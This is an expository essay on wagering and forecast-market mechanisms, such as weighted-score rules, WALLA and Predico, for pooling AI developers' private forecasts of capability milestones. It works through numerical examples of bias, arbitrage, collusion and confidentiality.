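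Suppose A and B always wager $10 million, while C wagers $10 million half the time and otherwise stays out. A believes the probability of success is 0.9 if C joins and 0.7 if it doesn't, which averages 0.8. A's best report is 0.814, a minor distortion that earns it only about $1,200 more on average than reporting 0.8.

Lambert and colleagues prove that the bias can't exceed E[*w*/*W*] / (1 − E[*w*/*W*]). This limit is about 0.01 for a participant with a hundredth of the total, so bias is a minor concern in a large market. But for a developer with a third of the total, the limit is 0.5, which is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

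In their own three-player example, the bias is much smaller. The event has a prior probability of one half. One player knows nothing and bets $1 for fun, and another knows the outcome and bets $10. The third bets $10 if it learns for certain that the event won't happen, and otherwise stays out. A large total is therefore a sign that the event won't happen, and the uninformed player reports 42/85, or 49.4 percent, instead of 50 percent. This is only partly reassuring for three AI developers, because the player who misreports has at most an eleventh of the money.

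The bias could be large if wagers varied more. Suppose B and C know the outcome and wager $10 million each if AI will reach the milestone, but only $0.5 million each if it won't, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to a failing project. If A thinks the probability is 0.5 and wagers $10 million, its best report is 0.88. This case is contrived, but the general bound allows it.

Differences in knowledge don't cause the bias by themselves. Lambert and colleagues also describe a case in which some players always have better evidence than others, yet everyone reports honestly because nobody's wager depends on what they have just learned. The quality of AI developers' evidence is less predictable, since a developer may have a decisive test result one month and nothing useful the next.

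### Why B profits whatever happens

The weighted-score mechanism has another weakness, which remains even if beliefs never change. B profits whether or not AI reaches the milestone, gaining $0.10 million if it does and $0.77 million if it does not. Chen and colleagues call such a riskless profit arbitrage.

It arises because, under the Brier score, the average of two different reports scores higher than the two reports do on average. The average of A's and C's reports is 0.55, which would score 0.80 if AI reached the milestone, while their own scores would average 0.74. If AI missed it, the figures would be 0.70 and 0.64. Someone in B's place could therefore report 0.55 without knowing anything about AI and collect $0.42 million either way.

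Chen and colleagues work out the full range of reports that earn such a profit. At the lower end, a participant's score equals the others' average score if the event happens, and at the upper end the two are equal if it doesn't. When A and C report 0.8 and 0.3, the range runs from 0.485 to 0.604.

This doesn't contradict the proof of truthfulness, because if B believes 0.5, it expects $0.43 million from an honest report and $0.42 million from reporting 0.55. Chen and colleagues also note that a would-be arbitrageur can't see the other reports before submitting its own. But in a small industry whose executives often talk about timelines, a range 12 points wide might not be hard to guess.

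Their remedy is to compare each participant's score with the score of the others' average report, instead of with the average of the others' scores:

net payoff = *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) × (own score − score of the others' average report)

The others' average report is itself a forecast, and no forecast beats another under both outcomes. B can no longer be sure of a profit. In millions of dollars, with wagers of $10 million each:

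| | A | B | C | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached, weighted-score mechanism | +2.20 | +0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Milestone reached, no-arbitrage mechanism | +2.13 | −0.32 | −2.45 | +0.63 |
| Milestone missed, weighted-score mechanism | −3.13 | +0.77 | +2.37 | 0 |
| Milestone missed, no-arbitrage mechanism | −3.20 | +0.35 | +2.22 | +0.63 |

The riskless profit now goes to the operator. That might suit a commercial operator, but it makes it harder to explain why developers would take part. B's expected profit falls from $433,000 to $17,000, although B may have the best evidence of the three. The developers as a group now lose money for certain, so the no-trade problem gets worse. The multiplier *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) is unchanged, and reports are as biased as before if wagers depend on private evidence.

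The new rule also gives up normality, which means that a participant expects to earn less when a rival's report moves to what the participant believes is the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that any mechanism with normality allows arbitrage, provided that payoffs vary continuously with reports and nobody loses money when everyone agrees. Without normality, B could gain by persuading C. If C moved from 0.3 to 0.5, the average report of B's rivals would rise from 0.55 to 0.65, further from B's own, and B's expected profit would rise from $17,000 to $150,000.

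### When developers submit one report

Removing arbitrage by one participant doesn't stop several from arranging it together. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, calculate what a coalition gains by replacing its members' honest reports with their average. Under the weighted-score mechanism, with the Brier score, the gain is:

(1 − coalition's share of all wagers) × (sum of each member's wager × its squared distance from the coalition's average)

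The gain is the same whatever the outcome. A and C, which are the furthest apart, would gain the $0.42 million calculated earlier. A and B would gain $0.15 million, and B and C would gain $0.07 million. All three together would gain nothing, because nobody would be left to take the money from. Companies with the most strongly opposed evidence therefore have the most reason to hide their disagreement.

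Developers can form a coalition without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe an intermediary, such as a website, that collects forecasts and pays each forecaster what they would have earned by entering separately. The intermediary submits a single average report and keeps the difference between what it receives and what it pays out. A trade association that handled its members' entries could do the same.

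The no-arbitrage mechanism makes collusion more profitable. If A and C both reported 0.55, their joint gain would rise from $0.42 million to $0.63 million, all of it from the operator's surplus.

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any truthful payment rule could prevent such guaranteed gains, but Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) found one in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*. For three forecasters, a simplified version pays each its own Brier score minus four times the score of the others' average report. This version works as long as nobody reports exactly 0 or 1, and the full version adds a term to cover those cases. A coalition's total payment depends only on its average report. If A and C replaced 0.8 and 0.3 with two reports of 0.55, they would gain nothing, and moving their average in either direction would cost them money under one of the two outcomes.

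This rule needs a sponsor, since the payments don't sum to zero. It also gives forecasters a different reason to collude. Each loses four points for every point scored by the others' average forecast, so each benefits when the others forecast badly. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of a group whose members all believe the probability is one half but agree to report certainty. Three developers who believed 0.5 and jointly reported 0.99 would each expect 0.72 points more than with honest reports. They could lose under one outcome, so this isn't arbitrage, but the forecast would be useless. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any truthful rule can prevent collusion that pays only on average.

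### A wager that measures expected advantage

Luo and colleagues return to the problem of changing beliefs. They call their design WALLA, for "advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation", where an LLM is a large language model. Its payoff rule is:

net payoff = wager × (own score − baseline − *c* × wager)

The baseline depends only on the other participants' reports and wagers. The operator chooses a positive constant *c* and charges each participant *c* times the square of their wager, so doubling a wager quadruples the charge.

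A's report now affects only A's own score, which the rule multiplies by A's wager. A knows its wager exactly, and the multiplier no longer contains the unknown total *W*, which caused the bias. If A changes its mind because C has joined, its best report is its new belief. The proof works for any beliefs, however A formed them.

The charge also replaces the original mechanism's all-or-nothing wagers with graded ones. Under WALLA, a participant that expects to beat the baseline by *a* points has an expected payoff of *aw* − *cw*². The payoff is highest when *w* = *a*/(2*c*), so the best wager is proportional to the expected advantage. A participant that expects to do worse than the baseline wagers nothing and drops out of the pooled forecast.

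Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. WALLA I uses the wager-weighted average of the others' scores, as the original mechanism does. It preserves normality but allows arbitrage. WALLA II uses the score of the others' average report, as Chen and colleagues do. It prevents arbitrage by a single participant but loses normality. The charge still reduces the arbitrage in WALLA I. Suppose the operator sets *c* at 0.05 per million dollars, so that even a participant expecting the largest possible advantage would wager only $10 million. If A and C wager equal amounts, someone who reports 0.55 is guaranteed at most about $20,000, compared with $417,000 under the original mechanism.

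With the same *c*, and assuming that the developers hold fixed beliefs and correctly anticipate one another's reports and wagers, WALLA I gives these results in millions of dollars:

| | A | B | C | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best wager | 2.10 | 0.66 | 2.00 | |
| Payoff if AI reaches the milestone | +0.60 | −0.02 | −1.00 | +0.42 |
| Payoff if it does not | −1.30 | +0.06 | +0.71 | +0.52 |

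The pooled forecast is 0.55. A and C wager about three times as much as B because they disagree more with the others, and each is sure the others are wrong. The calculation doesn't show that they know more. The wager measures the advantage a developer *expects*, so an overconfident developer gets too much weight. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models and suggest correcting the models' confidence against past results.

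In this example the operator makes money, but it can also lose. Suppose A wagers $10 million on a report of 1, B and C wager token sums on 0, and AI reaches the milestone. A wins $10 million and pays a $5 million charge. B and C lose almost nothing, so the operator has to cover nearly all of A's $5 million net gain. Luo and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the operator's loss cannot exceed 1/(4*c*), which is $5 million here, regardless of the number of participants or the size of their wagers. This possible subsidy also lets WALLA escape the no-trade theorem, which applies only when gains and losses sum to zero. Raising *c* reduces the operator's risk, but it also shrinks every wager and the penalty for a false report.

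### How WALLA performed with language models

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four small, openly available language models, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models' answers unchanged and gave each model a small extra network that set its wager. Each network's only inputs were its own model's internal state and past payouts, so no central system had access to every model's private information.

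One experiment resembles the developers' situation. Several copies of the same medical model answered yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and one copy, chosen at random for each question, also received the abstract of the relevant study. Alone, the model was right 63 percent of the time without the abstract and 88 percent with it. With four copies, an equal-weighted average was right 72 percent of the time and WALLA I 87 percent. With eight copies, the equal-weighted average fell to 67 percent, while WALLA I stayed at 87 percent. The networks had learned to wager heavily when their model had the abstract and almost nothing when it didn't. A central system that could read every model's internal state did only slightly better, scoring 88 percent with four copies.

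In a forecasting test that separated knowledge from confidence, Luo and colleagues wrote questions whose starting probability was 0.1 or 0.9, and gave one model evidence that often moved the correct answer towards one half. The informed model was therefore often the least confident. With four copies, weighting the models by confidence gave an average error of 44 points out of 100, compared with 33 for equal weights and 9 for WALLA I. This matters for developers because B's 0.5 could reflect either ignorance or the best evidence in the group. WALLA did worse in larger pools, though. With 12 copies, its error was 24 points, compared with 8 for the central system.

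The benefits were smaller when the models differed in skill but had no private information. With all four models, WALLA I scored 81.2 percent on medical exam questions, compared with 79.8 percent for the best single model and 76.5 percent for equal weights. On two general tests, it did slightly worse than the best single model. With two models, it beat equal weights by 0.3 points or less on all three tests. Wagering seems to help most when one participant has important evidence that the others lack.

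The payouts were less encouraging, since all four models lost money on average in one general test, although two of the losses were within the margin of error. The models could not leave, and Luo and colleagues note that their training method encourages continued participation, but a company that kept losing money could stop. The models also never tried to misreport, so the experiments test whether participants can learn sensible wagers, while the case for honest reports still rests on the proof. The networks learned from thousands of questions, whereas AI developers might face only a few milestones a year.

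### Choosing a design for three firms

A small group of known companies can get WALLA's main advantage, honest reporting when beliefs change, more easily. If A, B and C each commit to wager exactly $10 million before they see the relevant evidence, the total is always $30 million. Because the total can't vary with the outcome, the covariance in Lambert and colleagues' formula is zero and the original mechanism has no bias. Committing early also helps with the no-trade problem, because joining no longer reveals what a company has found. A developer that expected to be about as well informed as its rivals would expect to roughly break even, and a modest lump sum could persuade it to join. A developer that expected to know less than its rivals would need a larger sum.

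Equal, fixed wagers give a developer with a decisive test result no more weight than one with a hunch, and B would keep its riskless profit. That profit seems tolerable when only invited developers can take part, since an outsider can't enter just to collect it. The no-arbitrage mechanism would remove it, but the group would be certain to take a loss and would gain more from colluding. That mechanism makes more sense for an open market whose operator needs to make money.

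WALLA is more attractive if the sponsor wants to know which developer has the strongest evidence, but with so few participants, a developer's baseline can be undefined. If B and C both wager nothing, calculating A's baseline requires dividing by zero, so the operator would need a substitute, such as its own forecast. A developer can also lose more than its wager, because the charge comes on top of it.

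Collusion is a more serious danger, because the developers can now take money from the operator. Under WALLA I, B could wager $2.5 million on 0.5 while A and C made very small wagers on 1 and 0. B would score 0.75 against a baseline of 0.5 whatever the outcome, and the three could share a guaranteed profit of about $0.31 million without revealing anything they knew. WALLA II blocks this particular scheme, since the average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, the same as B's forecast.

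Every version still assumes that developers are risk-neutral, have no outside stake and cannot influence the outcome. WALLA may be more vulnerable to an outside stake than the original mechanism, because smaller wagers mean smaller penalties for misreporting. If A makes its best wager of $2.10 million, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 would cost it about $21,000 on average, compared with $67,000 under the original mechanism with $10 million wagers.

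## A forecast market with a paying client

Unless a sponsor adds money, the developers in a wagering mechanism can't all profit from sharing what they know. *A market for trading forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2024) adds a client who already has a forecast and pays a group of sellers to improve it. The sellers keep their proprietary data and submit only a forecast and a wager. Raja and colleagues had companies in energy, healthcare and logistics in mind, but AI developers are in much the same position. The dollar figures for A, B and C below are again illustrative calculations.

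### From the client's question to the final payment

The client first posts a question and gives the operator its own forecast and a reward rate, which determines how much it will pay for an improvement. Suppose the client is a government AI institute that puts the probability of the milestone at 0.5. It offers $10 million for each point by which the pooled forecast's Brier score exceeds that of its own forecast, and nothing if the pooled forecast does no better.

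The developers then submit their reports, each with a $10 million wager. The operator averages the reports, using the wagers as weights, and delivers the pooled forecast of 0.53 to the institute while there is still time to act on it. After the deadline, the operator scores everyone and makes two kinds of payment. The skill payment comes from the wagers and follows Lambert and colleagues' formula, so it sums to zero. The utility payment, *U*, comes from the client. Only sellers that scored higher than the client receive any of it, and they divide it in proportion to wager times score:

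seller's share of *U* = (own wager × own score) / (sum of wager × score for all sellers that outscored the client)

With honest reports, the payments in millions of dollars are:

| | A | B | C | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill payment if AI reaches the milestone | +2.20 | +0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Utility payment if AI reaches the milestone | +0.32 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Skill payment if it does not | −3.13 | +0.77 | +2.37 | 0 |
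| Utility payment if it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If AI reaches the milestone, the pooled forecast scores 0.782 and the institute's own forecast scores 0.75. The difference of 0.032 points costs the institute $0.32 million, all of which goes to A, the only developer that outscored it.

If AI misses the milestone, C is the most accurate of the three and easily outscores the client. But under this rule the client pays C nothing, because A's report pulled the pooled forecast in the wrong direction. The client pays B nothing in either case, because B agreed with it. Yet if B had the best evidence of the three, its agreement would be useful, because it would give the client good reason to keep its forecast.

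The sums are also small. A $0.32 million payment would hardly persuade a company to risk $10 million. The institute would have to offer a much higher rate to attract developers that doubted they had an advantage over the others, but higher rates give sellers a stronger reason to misreport.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

A client may want to know when AI will reach a milestone, not only whether it will by one deadline. Each developer then submits a probability for every possible date. The operator can score this forecast by averaging its Brier scores across all possible deadlines.

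The operator can pool these forecasts in two obvious ways. It can average the probabilities the developers give to each date, or average the dates at which their forecasts reach each probability, which is called quantile averaging. Suppose the deadline in the running example is 12 months away. A thinks AI is equally likely to reach the milestone at any time between months 4 and 14, B between months 7 and 17, and C between months 9 and 19. Their probabilities for month 12 are then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, as before.

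With equal wagers, both methods give 0.53 for month 12 and a median date about 11.7 months away. They differ on early and late dates:

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible dates | Months 4 to 19 | Months 6.7 to 16.7 |
| Middle 80 percent of the forecast | Months 7 to 16.5 | Months 7.7 to 15.7 |
| Probability by month 6 | 7 percent | 0 |

Averaging dates produces a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities. It also preserves the shape of the individual forecasts when they share one, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). Here, averaging the dates gives another flat forecast 10 months wide, while averaging the probabilities gives a wider one with the most probability in the middle.

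The literature doesn't settle whether it is better to average probabilities or quantiles. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, presents the case for averaging quantiles, which is that averaged probabilities tend to be underconfident. The review also cites a finding that quantile averaging works better when the individual forecasts have large biases. But *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that if the individual forecasts are too narrow, their quantile average can be too narrow as well. It proposes a compromise between the two methods and suggests testing them on past data from the intended application.

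AI developers have too few past milestones for such a test, so the choice has to depend on how the client would use the forecast. An institute preparing for dangerous capabilities would probably want to average probabilities. A gives AI a 20 percent chance of reaching the milestone by month 6, perhaps because it has seen an internal model come close, and quantile averaging erases that warning. Quantile averaging also fails if a developer thinks AI may never reach the milestone. If C gave that a 20 percent chance, there would be no date by which C was 90 percent confident that AI would have reached the milestone, so the pooled forecast would have no such date either, however sure A and B were.

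For a yes-or-no question, the method of averaging may matter less than the weights. Luo and colleagues got similar results in their experiments with language models when they replaced the ordinary weighted average with a geometric one. They concluded that the quality of the pooled forecast came mainly from the wagers.

### What a wind-power test measured

Raja and colleagues illustrate their market with numerical examples. Vitali and Pinson (2025) tested pooling on real wind-power data in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*. They trained nine forecasting models on 2024 data from Belgium's offshore wind farms, then pooled the models' forecasts for the last ten months of 2025. The pooled forecast's error was 5 to 9 percent lower than the best single model's, depending on which part of the distribution they measured. When each model missed a quarter of the sessions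 at random, the pool's error rose by no more than 3 percent.

Pooling can therefore produce better forecasts than the best individual seller, at least when the operator can learn the weights from hundreds of daily results. But the sellers in the test were forecasting models that did not choose their reports to make money, so the test doesn't show whether sellers would be honest. The case for honest reporting depends entirely on the mathematics.

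### Why B would exaggerate

Raja and colleagues call their mechanism "conditionally truthful" for sellers, a weaker claim than the one Lambert and colleagues proved for the skill payment alone. B's position shows how much weaker it is. B and the client both believe 0.5. Assume that A and C report honestly, and that the client pays a fixed sum *U* whenever the pooled forecast beats its own.

If B reports 0.5, its score always equals the client's, so it never receives any of *U*. If B reports 0.6 and AI reaches the milestone, B scores 0.84, which is above the client's 0.75. A scores 0.96, so B's share is 0.84/(0.96 + 0.84), or 47 percent. B thinks the milestone has a 50 percent chance of being reached, so it expects to receive about 0.23*U*. The false report costs B about $0.07 million in expected skill payment, so reporting 0.6 is more profitable than reporting honestly once *U* exceeds about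 $0.29 million.

But B can do better with a smaller lie. Reporting 0.501 would earn it 44 percent of *U* if AI reached the milestone, at an expected cost of about $7, so B has a reason to misreport even when *U* is tiny. This is because B's share jumps as soon as its score passes the client's. Exaggerating further adds little. With *U* at $1 million, B's best report is only about 0.512, which would raise the pooled forecast by less than half a percentage point.

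A fixed payment therefore makes B dishonest but does little damage. The damage is greater if the payment grows with the improvement, as it does when the client offers a reward rate. If AI reaches the milestone, B's exaggeration then increases both the total payment and B's share of it. At $10 million per point, B's best report is about 0.56. At $50 million per point, it is 0.76, and the pooled forecast rises from 0.53 to 0.62 without any new information.

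The natural defence of the mechanism is that a seller rarely knows enough to choose a profitable lie. B has to know the client's forecast and guess on which side of it the pooled forecast will fall. The operator could remove B's advantage by keeping the client's forecast secret until all the reports are in. If the client's forecast might be anywhere between 0 and 1, B has an even chance of outscoring it whatever B reports.

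Secrecy works less well for developers with stronger views. If A reports *r*, it outscores the client when AI reaches the milestone and the client's forecast is below *r*, or when AI misses the milestone and the client's forecast is above *r*. If every forecast by the client is equally likely, A's chance of outscoring it is 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), or 0.2 + 0.6*r*. This equals A's expected score under the simple linear rule, which rewards a false claim of certainty. The skill payment reduces A's incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. If a share of the client's money were worth $1 million to A, its best report would be about 0.845 instead of 0.8.

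Collusion would be more expensive for the client. If all three developers reported 1, their scores would be equal, so no money would move between them. At $10 million per point, the client would owe them $2.5 million if AI reached the milestone and nothing if it didn't, so they could sell a worthless forecast at no risk. This works because the client pays when the pool does better than the client's own forecast but gets no refund when the pool does worse. Requiring the developers to refund the client at the same rate would make the scheme lose money on average, but would also make the market less attractive to honest developers.

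### Paying for accuracy instead of contribution

These problems arise from trying to reward sellers for improving the client's forecast. Vitali and Pinson explain why it is hard to do this while keeping sellers honest. Under the axioms of Lambert and colleagues, each payment must be a sum of terms that each depend on one seller's score. A seller's contribution doesn't fit that form, because it depends on how its forecast combines with the others. The utility payment of Raja and colleagues doesn't fit either, because B's share depends on the ratio between its score and A's.

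The Shapley value is a common measure of contribution. The operator imagines adding the sellers to the pool one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the pool's score. If the pool starts from the client's forecast of 0.5 and AI reaches the milestone, A's contribution is +0.187 points, B's is +0.003 and C's is −0.157, which add up to the pool's total improvement of 0.032. B now gets a little credit, but C would have to pay for making the forecast worse.

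Paying each seller in proportion to its Shapley value would also encourage A to exaggerate. A wants the pool to be accurate, and it believes that B and C make the average too low. If A expects them to report honestly, its best report is 0.94. This brings the pool closer to what A believes, but it hides A's belief from a client that wants to see each report.

Several designs for energy markets use this method. In *Regression markets and application to energy forecasting* (2021), Pinson, Han and Kazempour propose a market in which one buyer pays many sellers for data that improve its model, with the money divided by Shapley values. AI developers would have to hand over the data they want to protect. In *Online coalitional games for real-time payoff distribution with applications to energy markets* (2023), by Raja and Grammatico, sellers provide forecasts instead, but a group's value is one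 minus the absolute error of its combined forecast. That may suit a quantity such as wind power, but for a yes-or-no milestone it is the linear rule again, which rewards sellers for claiming certainty.

Vitali and Pinson avoid the conflict by paying sellers only for accuracy. The client has no forecast of its own and agrees in advance to pay a fixed sum, so it can't lower the bill by lying about how good its own forecast was. The sellers stake no money. Each starts with an equal share, which the operator adjusts using Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. Part of the payment rewards a seller's latest forecast and the rest rewards its long-term record.

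Suppose the institute pays the three developers $3 million for one milestone and ignores past records. With Brier scores, the payments in millions of dollars are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the milestone | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| AI does not reach it | 0.53 | 1.12 | 1.36 |

Nobody can lose money, and B has no reason to move away from 0.5. Vitali and Pinson prove that honest reporting is best if the sellers are risk-neutral and act independently. Their analysis doesn't cover collusion or a single seller with several identities.

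The weakness is that the client pays about the same for good and bad forecasts. In the Belgian test, the highest and lowest earnings in any month differed by only 1 to 3 percent. One model received almost as much as the best seller over the whole period, although for most of the year the operator gave it little weight in two of the three quantities it forecast. Another had a large weight but came eighth out of nine in total reward.

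The incentive to be honest is similarly weak. With a $3 million payment, misreporting by 0.1 costs a developer $10,000 on average, compared with $67,000 when all three developers wager $10 million each. The institute would have to pay $20 million to deter misreporting as strongly as the wagers do. Wagers are a cheap way to create large penalties because the developers put up the money.

### A forecast market with real money

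Predico is a market for energy forecasts developed by INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. In the conference session *Predico*, Andrade (2026), a researcher at the institute, says it has run in operational pilots for more than a year. Elia, which operates Belgium's electricity grid, has been the only buyer in the pilot. Independent forecasters predict the output of its wind and solar resources, and the platform combines their forecasts into one.

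Under Predico's *Participation Rulebook*, Elia paid half the money by rank and half by contribution to the combined forecast, measured with methods such as Shapley values. Predico's newer *Elia Program* drops the contribution payments. Elia now pays €7,000 a month for each resource, almost entirely by rank, through daily prizes and a monthly league. Neither version uses wagers, so forecasters risk only their time.

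Rank prizes, like winner-takes-all contests, can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) analyses this flaw in winner-takes-all contests. Predico's prizes for lower places reduce the problem but don't remove it. When only three forecasters take part, the rulebook divides the rank money among them in the ratio 40 to 27 to 18. With an honest forecast of 0.5, B would always come second and receive 32 percent of the rank money. By reporting 0.81, B would come first if AI reached the milestone and last if it didn't, and would receive 34 percent on average.

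Elia's rulebook bans gaming the market, and violators risk removal, non-payment and possibly legal action. Repetition also discourages gaming, because each daily forecast covers 96 quarter-hour periods and a forecaster that exaggerates will usually do worse over a month. An operator would struggle to prove that an AI developer had gamed its forecast of a single milestone, and would have to wait months or years for enough further milestones to reveal a pattern.

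*Collaborative Forecasting Platform* (Carstens, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined day-ahead forecasts for Belgian offshore wind and solar power were 6 to 8 percent more accurate than the current operational forecasts, and that the improvement for probabilistic forecasts was 7 to 14 percent. Carstens and several colleagues work for Elia or INESC TEC, so they have an interest in the platform's success, but a grid operator can check such figures against its own measurements every day. These results are the best evidence that a client can buy better forecasts from competing sellers without buying their data. They come from a field where the sellers can't influence the weather and the client learns the outcome every 15 minutes.

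*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that traders submit evidence along with their beliefs. AI developers would not submit training logs, although one might release a single benchmark result if the market paid enough for it. The proposal builds on the logarithmic market scoring rule, a standard design for prediction markets in which the operator accepts a limited loss in exchange for information. The maximum loss is a constant the operator chooses, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes. With two outcomes and a constant of $10 million, a client that covered the operator's losses would pay at most $6.9 million and would know that limit before the market opened.

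### Who would pay for the forecast

Elia buys forecasts because errors in predicting wind power cost it money. A client for AI forecasts would need a similar reason, and the three most likely candidates would use the forecast differently.

**A government AI institute** could use the forecast to decide when to build new tests, warn other agencies or pay for defences. Such decisions often depend on whether a probability exceeds some threshold. Suppose that defences costing $21 million would prevent $40 million of damage if AI reached the milestone. They are worth buying if the probability is above 0.525, so an institute that had believed 0.5 would change its decision after seeing a pooled forecast of 0.53. If the defences cost $15 million, it would buy them at either probability, and the forecast would make no difference. Since the institute can't know beforehand what the developers will report,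 it would be paying for the chance that the forecast changes its decision. A reward rate based on the Brier score only roughly reflects the value of that chance.

An insurer could put a price on much smaller changes in the forecast. If its policies would cost it an extra $100 million should AI reach the milestone, a rise in the forecast probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds $3 million to its expected claims, and it can adjust its premiums to match. It could therefore set a reward rate from its own accounts. But it would want to keep the forecast from rival insurers, so the public would learn little from a market the insurer paid for.

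**A philanthropic funder** would use the forecast to time its grants, for example by paying for research on a danger before the relevant capability arrives. It would have the least reason to keep the forecast private. A fixed payment of the kind Vitali and Pinson propose might suit it best, because a foundation can budget more easily for a fixed sum than for an open-ended reward.

An institute or insurer that paid for improvement would also have to prove what its own forecast had been. Vitali and Pinson warn that a client could misreport this baseline, and they suggest auditing it. Elia's baseline is easier to verify because it publishes its forecasts. A client for AI forecasts could instead use the median of a public survey, which would be harder for it to manipulate. But the developers would then know exactly which number they had to beat, and B would know to report slightly more than 0.5.

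Several clients could also share the cost. Carstens and colleagues designed Predico to let several buyers pay jointly. An institute, an insurer and a foundation could together offer more than any of them would alone. They would first have to agree on who may see the forecast, because if the institute or the foundation insisted on publishing it, the insurer could read it without paying.

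## Keeping each developer's forecast confidential

A developer that joins a wagering mechanism may want to hide its data, its report and its wager. It never has to share the data, but the report can also be a valuable secret. If rivals learned that a leading developer had reported 0.8, they might bring forward their own releases. They might guess from a report of 0.3 by C that a training run had gone badly, and try to hire C's researchers. METR (2026), which tests unreleased models for AI developers, warns its staff that forecasting on public prediction markets is an easy way to leak inside knowledge. The wager can also reveal information, since a developer that stakes more than usual has probably learned something.

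The figures for A, B and C below are illustrative calculations from the published formulas.

### What A can learn from its own results

Suppose the three developers use the ordinary weighted-score mechanism and everyone knows each has wagered $10 million. The pooled forecast is 0.533, so the three reports sum to 1.6. Developer A subtracts its own report of 0.8 and learns that its rivals' reports sum to 0.8. It learns this before the deadline, when the information is most useful.

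After the event, A's payment gives it a second equation. If AI reaches the milestone, A gains $2.20 million, so its score of 0.96 must be 0.22 above the average. The average is therefore 0.74, and B's and C's scores sum to 1.26. Each Brier score is one minus a squared error, so the rivals' squared errors sum to 0.74. Calling their reports *x* and *y*:

*x* + *y* = 0.8

(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)² = 0.74

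The only solution is one report of 0.5 and one of 0.3. A can't tell from this which rival made which report, but might be able to work it out from a rumour about C's training run.

If only two developers take part, each can work out the other's report from the pooled forecast. If A reports 0.8 and the average is 0.65, B must have reported 0.5. In a pool of three, A and B can work out C's report by sharing their own. With four or more equally weighted participants, a single developer can't work out every report, but there are few frontier developers to recruit.

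Rounding the pooled forecast to 0.53 would do little to keep the forecasts confidential. If AI missed the milestone, developer A could still infer that one rival's forecast was between 0.49 and 0.53 and the other's was between 0.25 and 0.31.

### Randomised payments

Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, redesign the payments so that they reveal little about any one report. They had in mind employees who may be afraid to bet against their own team in a company's internal market. Their aim is plausible deniability, which they define using differential privacy, a guarantee that one participant's input changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The designer chooses ε, the privacy level, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, which Cummings and colleagues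 think may be acceptable in practice, although experts have no agreed standard.

The privacy guarantee covers what a developer's rivals are paid. Even if developers A and B compare their payments, no combination of payments may be more than 2.7 times as likely under one report by developer C as under another. C's own payment can still depend heavily on C's report.

Under exact budget balance, where payments always sum to zero, a mechanism cannot both keep forecasts confidential and reward accuracy. If A gains $2.20 million and B gains $0.10 million, they can add their gains and deduce that C lost $2.30 million. Protecting C would require making its payment almost independent of its report, which would remove the reward for accuracy. Cummings and colleagues therefore require the payments to sum to zero only on average.

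The obvious method is to add random noise to every payment, but it fails. The noise has to be unlimited in size to guarantee privacy, so a developer could lose more than its wager. Cutting off the extreme payments would prevent that, but honest reporting would no longer be the best strategy. Cummings and colleagues instead randomise the average with which the operator compares each score:

1. After the event, the operator calculates each developer's score, *s*, as usual.
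2. For each developer, the operator draws a random number that is either 1 or −*e*^−ε. The probability of drawing 1 is [(1 − *e*^−ε)*s* + *e*^−ε] / (1 + *e*^−ε), so a better score makes it more likely.
3. The operator averages the draws, weighting each by its developer's wager.
4. Each developer receives its wager × [(1 − *e*^−ε) × own score − average draw].

At level 1, the most accurate possible report draws a 1 with probability 73 percent, and the least accurate does so with probability 27 percent. These probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7, the largest factor the guarantee allows.

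On average, each draw equals the developer's score times 1 − *e*^−ε, so the expected payoff shrinks by the same factor, to 63 percent of the ordinary payoff at level 1. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, nobody gains on average by splitting a wager among subsidiaries, and nobody can lose more than they wagered. But penalties shrink along with rewards, so a misreport of 0.1 would cost A about $42,000 on average instead of $67,000.

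Any single payment is mostly luck. If AI reaches the milestone, the possible results in millions of dollars are:

| Developers whose draw is 1 | Probability | A | B | C | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 22% | −3.93 | −5.26 | −6.78 | +15.97 |
| Two | 44% | +0.63 | −0.70 | −2.22 | +2.29 |
| One | 28% | +5.19 | +3.86 | +2.34 | −11.39 |
| None | 5% | +9.75 | +8.42 | +6.90 | −25.07 |
| Average | | +1.39 | +0.06 | −1.45 | 0 |

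A made the best forecast but has a 22 percent chance of losing almost $4 million, while C made the worst and has a one in three chance of making money. A would need to forecast more than 100 milestones like this one before its expected profit was twice the standard deviation of the noise in its average result. The operator must also hold about $25 million in reserve. Cummings and colleagues suggest that an operator with many markets might be content to break even on average, but over a handful of milestones its gains and losses might not even out.

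The method works much better with many participants. Cummings and colleagues prove a limit on the noise in a payment that holds with any chosen probability. For equal wagers at level 1, the 95 percent limit is 1.86 times the wager, divided by the square root of the number of participants. With 300 participants, that is 0.11 times the wager. With three, it is 1.07 times the wager, which gives a developer almost no assurance about its payment.

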